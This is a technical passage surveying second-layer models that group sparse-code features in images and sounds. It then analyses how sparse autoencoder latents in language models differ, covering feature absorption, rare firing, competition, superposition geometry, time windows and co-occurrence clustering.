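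A unit that contrasts top and bottom does not imply that features in the two halves exclude each other. Suppose one unit raises the scales of a top feature and a bottom feature together, and another raises the first and lowers the second, all with weights of size 1. The log scales are $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$. If the two units vary independently, the covariance of the log scales is

$$\operatorname{Var}(v_1)-\operatorname{Var}(v_2).$$

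The magnitudes of features at the top and bottom of an image are positively correlated whenever overall contrast varies more than the balance between top and bottom. Karklin and Lewicki found that most pairs of features in natural images were positively dependent in magnitude, though some showed the reverse. An opponent unit may therefore describe a departure from the features' general tendency to be active together.

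In their controls, the algorithm recovered all ten known units from artificial data, and it learned only small, random weights from coefficients drawn independently. The second result makes it unlikely that the algorithm produces strong opponent units from noise. However, like the test of the sound model, the controls did not include data with families but no opponents.

Karklin and Lewicki also divided each coefficient by its estimated scale and found that the dependence between magnitudes disappeared in the pairs they examined. But the model had estimated each scale from the same coefficients, so some of the reduction in dependence could come from fitting the individual patch. A stricter test would hide some coefficients and predict their scales from the rest.

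In 2009, the same two researchers published a related model that describes the pixels directly, without a separate list of first-layer coefficients. It treats a patch as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $C$, where

$$\log C=\sum_j y_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,b_kb_k^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each $b_k$ is a direction in the space of patches, and $y_j$ is the activity of a unit. If the directions are orthogonal, raising a unit's activity increases variation along the directions it weights positively and decreases variation along those it weights negatively. A unit can therefore contrast two sets of directions, as in the 2005 model. It can also describe how correlations between pixels change with context, which the 2005 model could do only through the scales of a fixed set of features.

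### Links between pairs of features

A second layer can do without units altogether and learn a number for each pair of features. Garrigues and Olshausen, in *Learning Horizontal Connections in a Sparse Coding Model of Natural Images*, gave each feature a state $g_i$, equal to 1 when the feature is active and −1 when it is silent. The probability of a pattern of states is

$$p(g)\propto\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}J_{ij}g_ig_j+\sum_i b_ig_i\Big).$$

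This is an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The bias $b_i$ sets how often a feature is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ is the direct link between two features once all the others are taken into account. If the feature for one segment of a line is linked to the feature for the second segment, and the second to the third, then the first and third will tend to be active together even if the coupling between them is zero.

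With every other state held constant, switching feature $j$ on multiplies the odds that feature $i$ is active by $e^{4J_{ij}}$, where $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between them. The couplings learned from natural images lay roughly between −0.06 and 0.12, so a single link changes the odds by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.6, though many weak links can add up to a strong effect.

Garrigues and Olshausen used 256 features and 16-by-16-pixel patches. The ten most positive couplings joined features of similar orientation, while most of the ten most negative joined features of dissimilar orientation. The strongest positive couplings were larger in magnitude than the strongest negative ones. Most links were local, but they did not mainly connect segments along a common line, so the results did not support the idea that such links help the visual system follow contours.

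The researchers compared the frequencies of all 1,024 possible on/off patterns of ten strongly linked features with the pairwise model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions, was 0.02 for the pairwise model and 0.1 for one that treated the features as independent. Most of the dependence in this group was therefore pairwise. The figures may not be typical of the whole dictionary, because the researchers chose these features for their strong links.

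With the full model as its prior, the code used about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction error. Although the model better described which features occur together, it was no better than ordinary sparse coding at removing noise or filling in missing parts of an image.

Two choices in the procedure could affect the couplings. Garrigues and Olshausen divided each patch by its standard deviation, which removes overall contrast as a common cause of activity. This also fixes the total variation in a patch, so strong activity in one feature leaves less for the others, which could produce some negative links. The couplings also describe codes that were computed by assuming the features are independent, as does the second layer of the sound model.

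Gregor, Szlam and LeCun, in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*, instead put the links into the search for the code, where they change which features become active. They replaced the usual sparsity penalty with a cost for each pair, giving the objective

$$\lVert x-Ds\rVert_2^2+\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,|s_i|\,|s_j|,\qquad C_{ij}\ge0,\quad C_{ii}=0.$$

If $C_{12}=C_{21}=0.5$, features 1 and 2 together add a penalty of 6 when their strengths are 2 and 3, but either feature alone adds no penalty. Features with no penalty between them can be active together, so the model can represent families as well as exclusion.

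In one set of experiments, the researchers chose in advance which features would oppose each other by penalising their joint use, and the dictionary adapted to those penalties. When they arranged the features on a grid and penalised joint use at intermediate distances, training placed features with similar orientations close together. When they arranged the features on a tree and penalised the joint use of different branches, edges of similar orientation ended up on the same branch. Inhibition alone can therefore produce an arrangement much like that of topographic ICA.

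They also learned the costs from the data, using non-negative coefficients. Each feature's costs had to add up to a fixed total $\alpha$, and no single cost could exceed $\beta$. For given codes, the best costs minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,m_{ij},\qquad m_{ij}=\sum_n s_{i,n}s_{j,n},$$

where $n$ runs over the training examples. The costs therefore go to pairs with the least joint activity. On images of faces, the system learned to place different facial features at the correct locations.

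The formula does not compare joint activity with the amount expected by chance, so low joint activity can reflect a feature's rarity rather than mutual exclusion. Suppose features A and B are each active in 10 per cent of images and occur together in 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the expected 1 per cent. A rare feature R is active in 1 per cent of images and independent of A, so the two occur together in 0.1 per cent. If all active coefficients have the same strength, the formula favours a penalty between A and R over one between A and B, although only A and B occur together less often than expected by chance.

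The fixed total also forces each feature to have at least $\alpha/\beta$ rivals, even if it isn't mutually exclusive with any other feature in the data. And the penalties discourage joint use, so they can reduce the joint activity that the next update measures. A learned penalty is therefore weaker evidence of opposition than a negative coupling in the Ising model, which accounts for how often each feature is active.

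### Contours and corners

Other researchers used second layers to explain responses in V2, the visual area that receives much of its input from the primary visual cortex. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, stacked two restricted Boltzmann machines, networks of binary hidden units connected to a layer of inputs but not to each other. Given inputs $x_i$, the probability that hidden unit $j$ is on is

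$$P(h_j=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(b_j+\sum_i w_{ij}x_i)/\sigma^2\big)}.$$

The researchers trained a first layer of 400 units on natural image patches, then passed the units' activation probabilities to a second layer of 200 units. A penalty kept average activity low, with a target of 2 per cent in the first layer and 5 per cent in the second.

Most second-layer weights were close to zero, with a few strongly positive or negative. Some units combined edges along a line, and others combined edges that met at a corner or junction. Lee and colleagues tested the units on pairs of lines at various angles and compared the responses with recordings from macaque monkeys. They left out units that responded more to random blurry patterns than to edges and corners. Of the rest, 17 per cent responded most to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22 per cent of the monkeys' neurons.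 In a network without the sparsity penalty, the figure was 2 per cent.

With signed weights, such a unit can combine the presence of some edges with the absence of others. But a hidden unit is either on or off, so representing the reversed pattern would take another unit, whereas a unit in the variance model can represent it with a negative activity. The comparison with V2 tested which lines excite a unit, so it provides little evidence about the features with negative weights.

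Hosoya and Hyvärinen's 2015 model of V2 starts with hand-designed edge filters. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz, 2021) describes the model's steps and tests a variant. The model pairs filters whose light and dark bands are offset by a quarter of a cycle, then takes the square root of the sum of their squared outputs. This gives 1,296 measures of edge strength, one for each combination of 36 positions, 12 orientations and 3 spatial frequencies. The model reduces these to 100 dimensions, applies a version of ICA with 800 outputs and sets negative results to zero.

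Bowren and colleagues replaced the last stage with non-negative sparse coding. As they increased the sparsity penalty, more learned elements resembled curves and corners. An element could have positive weights on some edges and negative weights on others, so it could mark an edge as absent as well as present. This variant classified images worse than the ICA version, but with a strong enough penalty it filled in deleted regions better.

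A second layer of this type can also join features that the first layer separates. In *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005), ordinary ICA on similar measures of edge strength combined fine and coarse patterns at the same place and orientation. A sharp edge in a photograph activates both, so they form a family even though the filters look different.

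In the sound model's pilot experiments, an ordinary sparse code over the coefficients did not give comparable results. For images, however, a linear second layer found meaningful combinations once an earlier step had removed the exact position of the light and dark bands. Predicting scales is one way to ignore uninformative variation in the coefficients, and pooling them first is another.

### Features on a continuous surface

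All these designs treat the dictionary as a list of distinct features. In 2018, Chen, Paiton and Olshausen proposed the sparse manifold transform, which treats the features as samples from a continuous surface. For example, an edge can have any position and orientation, but a dictionary contains only some of the combinations. When an edge moves smoothly through a video, its code jumps from one set of features to another.

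The transform multiplies the list of coefficients $s_t$ in frame $t$ by a matrix $P$ and chooses $P$ to make the result change as smoothly as possible. It minimises

$$\sum_t\left\lVert P\left(s_t-\frac{s_{t-1}+s_{t+1}}{2}\right)\right\rVert^2,$$

so that each frame lies close to the midpoint of the frames before and after it. A constraint on the variance of the result rules out the trivial solution in which $P$ is zero. Each column of $P$ gives one feature a position, and features that follow one another in moving images end up close together.

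This grouping suits features that tile a continuous range, since it does not have to draw a boundary within the range. Two neighbouring edge features can belong to the same family even if they are rarely active together because one replaces the other as the edge turns. The entries of $P$ can be positive or negative. Opposite signs place two features on different sides of a coordinate, but the features need not exclude each other or point in opposite directions.

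### Where the nonlinear step comes in

Most of these methods apply a nonlinear function before or while they look for groups. The pooling models square the coefficients, the Ising model reduces them to on/off states, and the deep belief network converts its inputs to probabilities. The variance model uses an exponential to turn a unit's activity into a scale. Karklin and Lewicki's artificial data show why a nonlinearity is needed, since the coefficients had no linear correlations and ICA therefore could not recover the patterns.

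The sparse manifold transform is an exception, because its second step is linear. When its coefficients are non-negative, the lateral inhibition model also needs no extra nonlinearity. In both cases, the search for a sparse code is nonlinear and can expose the dependence before grouping.

Suppose a first layer sets negative values to zero, as a ReLU encoder does. In the eight patches from the start of the section, each feature is then active in two patches, and both are active in one. If the features were independent, they would be active together in only half a patch on average, so the link now appears in ordinary counts. A second layer over SAE latents may therefore not need another squaring step to detect which latents occur together. It still has to represent negative links to find opponents.

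The table compares the designs. In the column for weights, "signed" means that they can be positive or negative.

| Design | Input | Nonlinearity | Weights | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subspace analysis | Signed ICA coefficients | Squares, summed within groups | Non-negative, fixed | Separate families |
| Topographic ICA | Signed ICA coefficients | Squares, summed over neighbours | Non-negative, fixed | Overlapping families |
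| Variance model | Signed ICA coefficients | Exponential rule for scales | Signed, learned | Families and contrasts |
| Covariance model | Pixels | Exponential of a matrix | Signed, learned | Contrasts between sets of directions |
| Ising model | Sparse coefficients | On/off threshold | Signed, learned | Pairs that attract or exclude |
| Lateral inhibition | Sparse coefficients | Absolute value, if signed | Non-negative costs, fixed or learned | Pairs kept apart; families free of costs |
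| Sparse deep belief network | First-layer probabilities | Logistic function | Signed, learned | Contours, corners and junctions |
| V2 model, sparse-coding variant | Outputs of edge filters | Squares, summed in pairs | Signed, learned | Curves and corners |
| Sparse manifold transform | Sparse coefficients over time | Only in the sparse code | Signed, learned | Neighbourhoods on a surface |

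## How SAE latents differ from natural-signal coefficients

SAE latents are never negative and mostly zero, like the coefficients in the sound model, so most second layers for sounds and images could run on them with few changes. But those second layers find meaningful groups only if the dependencies between coefficients come from the signal. The SAE's training and the language model also affect which latents fire together. Some of these influences hide families, and others create opponent pairs that do not correspond to any opposition in the text.

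### Nested features become exclusive latents

Many concepts in text are nested. For example, every labrador is a dog. Dorrell showed that an optimal sparse code cannot contain a latent for labradors that fires only where a latent for dogs fires. A second layer over such a code therefore cannot rely on that nesting to put the two concepts in one family.

Take two latents $a$ and $b$ whose decoder directions form an angle $\theta$, and consider the tokens $t$ on which $a$ is silent. If both latents are silent on at least one token, a code can be optimal only if

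$$\max_{t:\,z_{a,t}=0}\ \frac{z_{b,t}}{\bar z_b}\ \ge\ 1-\cos\theta,$$

where $\bar z_b$ is the average strength of $b$ over all tokens, including those where it is zero. When the condition fails, some small change to the code lowers the training loss. If $a$ stands for dogs and $b$ for labradors, $b$ never fires while $a$ is silent, so the left side is zero. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, which would make the two directions identical.

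A proof in *A is for Absorption* shows how absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the language model represents "dog" and "labrador" by two directions of length 1 at right angles, and adds them for a labrador. Two separate latents then need a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. The SAE can instead point the labrador latent along the sum of the two directions and leave the dog latent inactive, and the reconstruction stays perfect. In the proof the total falls to 1, but partly because the labrador latent's decoder direction can grow longer, which lowers the penalty by itself. With directions of fixed length 1, the total is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is still less than 2.

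The change does no harm on other tokens, because the labrador latent fires only on dogs. If it also fired on other things, its new direction would add an unwanted "dog" component on those tokens.

Splitting and absorption both replace the nesting with mutually exclusive latents, which easily satisfy the condition. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others", here the dogs that have no latent of their own.

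Absorption can reverse the sign of a link in a second layer. *A is for Absorption* includes a toy experiment in which a parent feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and a child feature in 5 per cent, always together with the parent. The two features therefore occurred together four times as often as they would by chance. In the trained SAE, the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, so the two latents never fired together.

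Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied across inputs, its latent still fired alongside the child's, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. With the same firing rates, the parent latent averages about 0.21 over all inputs, so the strengths of the two latents would look almost unrelated, even though the child feature still implied the parent. On/off patterns would show the link, since the latents often fire together.

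Decoder directions may preserve some of the relationship. In the toy case, the child's direction ends up at 45 degrees to the parent's, close enough for a method that compares directions to pair them. The relationship was less clear in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, where the latent for "short" had absorbed the feature "starts with S". The cosine between the latent's direction and the "starts with S" direction estimated by a linear classifier was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's value, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, which compensated. A comparison of directions could easily miss this small component, yet removing it took away most of the latent's effect on the model's answer when it was asked for the word's first letter.

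Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 per cent of about 65,000 tokens of web text similar to the training data, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 per cent raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

This is good evidence against strict nesting, but the test is easy to pass. Suppose latent $b$ fires on 1 per cent of tokens with strength 10, so its average is 0.1. If its direction is orthogonal to $a$'s, it passes if it fires at 0.1 on a single token where $a$ doesn't fire. A latent that fires alongside another 999 times out of 1,000 would probably pass. An optimal code can therefore contain strong families, as long as their members sometimes fire separately.

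Nested pairs did appear when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it fired so widely that a latent for words like "as" and "like" fired only when it did. In English web text, the grammatical latents in such pairs nearly always fired without the foreign-word latent. A second layer fitted to French text would therefore link latents that are largely unrelated in English.

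Wider dictionaries make exclusion more common because, when two latents fire on the same token, a spare latent pointing along their combined contribution could replace them at a lower penalty. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, the best code has at most one active latent per token. A second layer applied to single tokens would then find no families. Real SAEs are far from this limit, but the result suggests that families based on joint firing should be easier to find in narrow SAEs than in wide ones.

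The mathematical guarantees for SAEs also favour features that rarely occur together. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that one training method recovers the true features of artificial data under certain conditions. One condition is that, for every pair of features, the fraction of one feature's occurrences that also include the other must be well below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, where this threshold is about 6 per cent, recovery dropped sharply as the fraction approached it. For 32,768 features the threshold would be about 0.6 per cent. The guarantee therefore does not cover families whose members often occur together, which are the ones a second layer would find most easily.

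Dorrell's condition should apply to sound as well as language, because the first layer of the sound model also has non-negative coefficients and an L1 penalty. But that layer has only 128 features, so it has much less room to split its categories.

### Rare firing hides exclusion

Most latents fire on very few tokens. In Dorrell's sample, nearly two-thirds of the GPT-2 latents fired on fewer than 1 token in 500. An SAE with about 16,000 latents, 20 active at a time, has an average firing rate of about 1 in 800. In Lee and colleagues' image network, the target for average first-layer activity was 2 per cent. Two independent units that are each active on 2 per cent of patches would be active together about 400 times in a million patches, while two independent latents that each fire on 1 token in 1,000 would fire together about once in a million tokens.

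If two independent latents have firing rates $p_a$ and $p_b$, the probability of seeing no coincidence in $N$ tokens is approximately

$$e^{-N p_a p_b}.$$

To reject independence at a significance level $\alpha$ because no coincidence occurred, one therefore needs

$$N=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p_a p_b}$$

tokens. For $\alpha=0.05$ the logarithm is 3.0, which gives 3 million tokens at firing rates of 1 in 1,000. But 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs, and at this level 5 per cent of the independent ones could look exclusive by chance. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of pairs raises the logarithm to 23.1, and the requirement to about 23 million tokens.

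| Firing rate of each latent | Coincidences expected per million tokens | Tokens needed, one pair | Tokens needed, all pairs of 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 30,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3 million | 23 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 300 million | 2.3 billion |

These figures apply to pairs of latents that never fire together. If two latents at the middle rate fire together half as often as chance predicts, even a test of that pair alone would need about 11 million tokens to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The calculation also treats tokens as independent draws, but latents often fire in bursts. This makes a long stretch without coincidences more likely by chance, so the test would need still more tokens.

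Co-occurrence is much easier to establish. For the same two latents, 13 coincidences in a million tokens would be significant even after the correction for all pairs, though each latent would fire without the other in nearly 99 per cent of its activations. A second layer fitted to a limited amount of text will therefore tend to find many families and few opponents, even if the two are equally common. The opponents it does find are likely to be among the most frequent latents, including the dense antipodal pairs that split one signed variable between them.

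Context can make exclusion easier to detect. Suppose two latents fire only in recipes, which make up 1 per cent of the text. Within recipes, each fires on 1 token in 10, so if they were independent there, they would coincide on 1 token in 100. About 300 recipe tokens without a coincidence would be enough to reject independence for one pair. Opponents that are alternatives within the same kind of text should therefore be much easier to find than latents that belong to different kinds of text. Magnitude models may have an advantage over plain counts here, because their units can represent the context.

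### Competition between latents

In a TopK SAE, exactly $k$ latents are active on each token. This forces some negative correlation, and it is easy to work out how much. Let $m$ be the number of latents, and suppose for simplicity that their on/off states all have the same variance $v$. Their sum is always $k$, so its variance is zero:

$$m v+m(m-1)\,\bar c=0,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average covariance between two latents. The average correlation is therefore

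$$\frac{\bar c}{v}=-\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

For 32,768 latents this is about −0.00003. With $k$ active latents per token, the limit lowers the expected number of times two latents fire together by a fraction of about $1/k$. If $k$ is 33, two latents that each fire on 1 token in 1,000 would fire together 0.97 times in a million tokens instead of once. Some SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token and weakens the effect.

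Competition between similar latents matters more. For decoder directions $w_i$ of length 1, and leaving out the offset, the best sparse code satisfies

$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(w_i\cdot x-\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,z_j-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

Dorrell derives a version of this known formula from the optimality conditions. Each latent's strength is the match between its direction and the activation, minus a small penalty and an amount that depends on how strongly similar latents fire. Suppose the activation is exactly five times $w_1$, and the cosine between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is 0.8. Ignoring the penalty, latent 2 on its own would have a strength of 4. But latent 1 fires at 5, which subtracts $0.8\times5=4$ and leaves latent 2 at zero. Latents at right angles do not affect each other this way.

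An ordinary SAE encoder has no built-in subtraction, but it can learn to imitate it during training. In the toy experiment on absorption, the parent latent's encoder weights acquired a negative component along the child feature, which turned the parent latent off whenever the child feature was present.

This should make near-synonyms, and latents that each cover part of a continuous concept, look like opponents, even though these are the latents we would most want in the same family. A second layer with signed weights could give them opposite signs although they point in similar directions. In the sound model's opponent units, by contrast, features with opposite signs differed more than features with the same sign.

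Features compete in the same way when a sparse code is fitted to sounds or images, but SAE dictionaries usually contain more near-duplicates. Karklin and Lewicki learned 400 features for patches of 400 pixels. Chen and colleagues used about 66,000 latents for activations with 1,536 dimensions, or about 43 per dimension. One could separate opposition from competition by comparing negative links between similar latents with those between latents at right angles.

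### Language models place related features together

Unlike a microphone or camera, a language model can rearrange a signal according to which features tend to occur together, because training determines the direction it uses for each feature. It appears to represent more features than its layers have dimensions (superposition), so many of these directions have to overlap.

In 2022, researchers studied how models arrange features, using toy models that compressed a few artificial features into two dimensions. When four features formed two pairs whose members always occurred together, the models placed the members of each pair at right angles. Three such pairs didn't have enough room for this, so the models placed the members of each pair side by side. They placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

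These toy features had simple, artificial correlations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the statistics of real text instead. They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. They then trained a network to compress this list into a smaller number of dimensions and recover it. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate for word $i$ is

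$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)f_j+b_i\Big).$$

The sum is interference from other words. If two words often occur together, interference between them helps. For example, "December" can contribute to the estimate for "Christmas" when their directions are similar. In 81 per cent of the test chunks containing "Beatles", the network's estimate for the word was better in context than for the word alone. Earlier work had mostly treated interference as noise that the ReLU and a negative offset $b_i$ should remove.

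In a network with 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but strengthened again with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. The twelve months lay on a circle in calendar order, which matched how often they occurred in the same chunks.

The amount of compression can change how feature directions are arranged even when the correlations stay the same. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, they were all at right angles. An antipodal pair can therefore result from a shortage of dimensions as well as from an opposition in the data.

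Similar geometry can also arise without any correlation between features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, such as north-west, with each pair of cities appearing only once. The network learned directions for the cities' coordinates, and plotting the cities along them gave a map. The full network was 98 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell to 93 per cent when only these directions were kept, and to 22 per cent when they were removed. The cities had similar representations because the task required their coordinates.

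If language models behave like these small networks, decoder directions already contain some of the information that a second layer would extract from joint firing. Agreement between a grouping by direction and a grouping by firing would then be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements. The experiments used simple networks with words as features, so they do not show how much of the geometry in a language model arises this way, or how well an SAE would recover it.

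### Latents have no natural axes

Młynarski and McDermott could check the groups in their sound model against time, frequency and modulation. They did not give the second layer each feature's position on these axes, so it was informative that grouped features were close together. Image features likewise have a position, an orientation and a spatial frequency. An SAE latent has only an index in the dictionary, a decoder direction and a record of when it fires.

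The language model may have learned similar directions for features because they occur together, so comparing decoder directions may not be a reliable substitute. A group of features that fire together could pass this test without having anything else in common.

Verbal descriptions are another option. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe each latent from examples of text where it fired, then to predict from the description whether it would fire on other text. The average score was about 0.83, but the researchers warn that both steps are noisy and depend on the judging model. Descriptions also make it easy to find a theme after the fact. A fair test would fix the descriptions first and compare each group with random groups of latents that have similar firing rates.

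Some properties of text provide independent axes. *A is for Absorption* used the first letter of a word, and Bhalla and colleagues used a word's part of speech, the subject of an exam question and the question a token came from. Position in the text is another axis. Dorrell found a latent that fired often in the first 40 tokens of a passage and almost never later. Each of these axes applies to only some latents, whereas every audio feature has a frequency. A second layer over latents might therefore find real groups that we can't confirm with any available axis.

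### The time window changes the answer

Two latents that never fire on the same token can still belong together over a longer passage, as the letter and digit latents for base64 do. In an invented set of 1,000 paragraphs of 100 tokens each, 50 are recipes. One latent fires on five quantities in each recipe, and another fires on five ingredients, which are always different tokens. Neither latent fires outside the recipes, so both are active in the same 50 paragraphs.

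| Window | Windows with quantities | Windows with ingredients | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 250 of 100,000 | 250 of 100,000 | 0 | 0.6 |
| One paragraph | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 |

The token counts give weak evidence of exclusion, while the paragraph counts give strong evidence of a family in the same text. The circle of months also depends on a wide window, since a single word cannot be both "January" and "February". A second layer given one word at a time would find only that the months exclude each other.

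Sounds raise the same issue, but the sound model deals with part of it by giving each weight a short time course. For text, the useful range could be anything from the next token to the whole document, and it may differ between groups.

Bhalla and colleagues built a time scale into the SAE itself. They reserved 20 per cent of the latents for slowly changing, high-level features and left the rest free to change from token to token. Training takes pairs of neighbouring tokens from many texts. If $h_t^{(i)}$ lists the strengths of the high-level latents at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two lists, the loss includes the term

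$$-\log\frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)},h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)},h_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

along with a matching term that compares each earlier token with the later tokens. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens of the same text have similar high-level latents and tokens from different texts do not. Without the comparison between texts, the SAE could satisfy the requirement by keeping these latents constant everywhere.

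The researchers compared the result with an SAE divided into the same two sets but trained with no such term. They measured how sharply the latents changed between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations. On Gemma 2, the high-level latents scored 0.10, against 0.15 in the comparison SAE, and the other latents scored 0.15, against 0.12. Much of this difference follows directly from the training objective. A more informative result is that the subject of a question became easier to read from the latents, although training had used no subject labels.

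They then varied the time scale on Pythia-160m, a smaller language model. They sometimes paired a token with one up to about 25 positions earlier, instead of always using the one immediately before it. Classifier accuracy rose 11 percentage points for identifying which question a token came from, fell 10 points for part of speech, and hardly changed for subject. The time scale therefore affects which features the first layer learns, before any second layer groups them.

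A second layer with a wide window could link latents from unrelated documents, because training data often packs several documents into one sequence. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some high-level latents kept firing after the subject had changed.

### Combinations that the language model has already computed

In models of sounds and images, the first layer works on fairly raw signals. A cochleagram contains clicks and harmonics but has no separate entry for their combinations, so the second layer has to find those combinations. A language model's activations, by contrast, have already passed through several layers that combine features.

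Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window. To predict the word "burglary", the model has to combine both ideas at one token. A later layer may then have a direction for burglary, and an SAE trained on that layer could have an ordinary latent for it. In an SAE trained on an earlier layer, the same idea might appear only as a group of latents that fire in the same passage.

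Layers also move information between tokens. *A is for Absorption* could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model had copied the first letter of a word to the position where it gives its answer. Two latents that fire on the same token in a late layer may therefore describe different words.

A wide SAE can also create combinations that the language model does not have, as the example of coloured shapes suggests. So a latent for a combination is not enough to show that the model computed it. We would also have to check whether the model has a separate direction for the combination, or whether later layers respond to it as more than the sum of its parts.

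An SAE can also hide which features the model combined to produce another feature. Suppose a layer contains directions for footprints, windows and burglary, and burglary appears only when the other two do. Training then favors a burglary latent that absorbs the other two features, so their own latents stay off when it fires. A second layer might find that the burglary latent excludes the footprint and window latents, although the model combined those two features to infer burglary.

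## Clusters of latents that fire together

The simplest second layer requires no training. An analyst counts how often each pair of latents fires together and converts the count into an affinity, a score for how strongly the two are linked. A clustering algorithm then divides the resulting weighted graph of latents into groups. Researchers have applied this method to SAEs since 2024. It makes few assumptions, but the groups depend on which affinity the analyst uses and on the stretch of text over which the analyst counts. The method is also poorly suited to finding opponents.

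### Measures of joint firing

The analyst first chooses a window, such as a token or a document, and records which latents fire in each window. The table gives invented counts for two latents in 10,000 windows.

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| A silent | 50 | 9,750 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the latents were independent, they would fire together in about 2 windows, but they do so in 50. Write $n_{11}$ for the windows in which both fire, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ for those in which only A or only B fires, and $n_{00}$ for the rest. The Jaccard similarity is the share of windows with at least one of the latents that contain both:

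$$J=\frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}=\frac{50}{250}=0.20.$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two on/off patterns. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the latents' totals and $N$ for the number of windows,

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}\approx0.34.$$

It is zero for independent latents and negative for latents that fire together less often than chance predicts.

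Mutual information measures how much knowing the state of one latent reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I=\sum_{a,b\in\{0,1\}}p(a,b)\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information $I$ for this pair is 0.0134. Its maximum depends on each latent's entropy, $H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ for a firing rate $p$, which measures how uncertain the latent's state is before the other's is known. Normalised mutual information therefore divides $I$ by $\sqrt{H_AH_B}$. The entropies here are 0.098 and 0.056, so the result is about 0.18.

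These measures can rank pairs differently. Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance overlap, so two independent latents that each fire in 40 per cent of windows score 0.25, more than the linked pair in the table. Phi and normalised mutual information are both zero in that case. Unequal firing rates can also lower Jaccard similarity and phi. If a specific latent fires only where a general one does, but a hundredth as often, their Jaccard similarity is 0.01 and phi is about 0.1. The overlap coefficient, which divides the joint count by the rarer latent's total, is 1.

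### Clusters on single tokens

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often latents fired together on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2 Small, they compared seven SAEs on the same layer, with between 768 and 49,152 latents, on a sample of about 2 million tokens. They ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise. In Gemma, they also had to leave out special tokens such as the marker that opens each text, because many latents fired on it at once.

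They used Jaccard similarity as the affinity, which produced so many weak links that most of the graph formed a single connected group. They therefore raised the minimum similarity for a link until the largest group had no more than 200 latents. Most latents then had no links left, and the others formed small clusters. Wider SAEs had smaller clusters and a lower share of latents in clusters, although that share eventually levelled off. This agrees with Dorrell's argument that spare latents can replace combinations of latents.

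Clarke and colleagues describe most latents as independent, but an isolated latent just has no link above the cut-off. It could still have many weak links, or it could be one that doesn't fire when certain other latents do. The search also sets a different cut-off for each SAE, which may explain some of the change in cluster size.

The comparison with chance needs no cut-off. The number of joint firings varied more across pairs than the latents' separate firing rates predicted, with some pairs firing together far more often than expected and many less often. The excess was smaller in wider SAEs. The pairs below chance are only weak evidence that some latents exclude each other, because in a sample of this size many pairs of rare latents would never fire together even if they were independent.

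### Composition and ambiguity

To find out what the clusters represent, Clarke and colleagues collected text on which a cluster's latents fired. They plotted the latents' firing strengths using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In many of the cases they examined, latents fired together because they either described parts of a single idea or stood for different readings of an ambiguous word.

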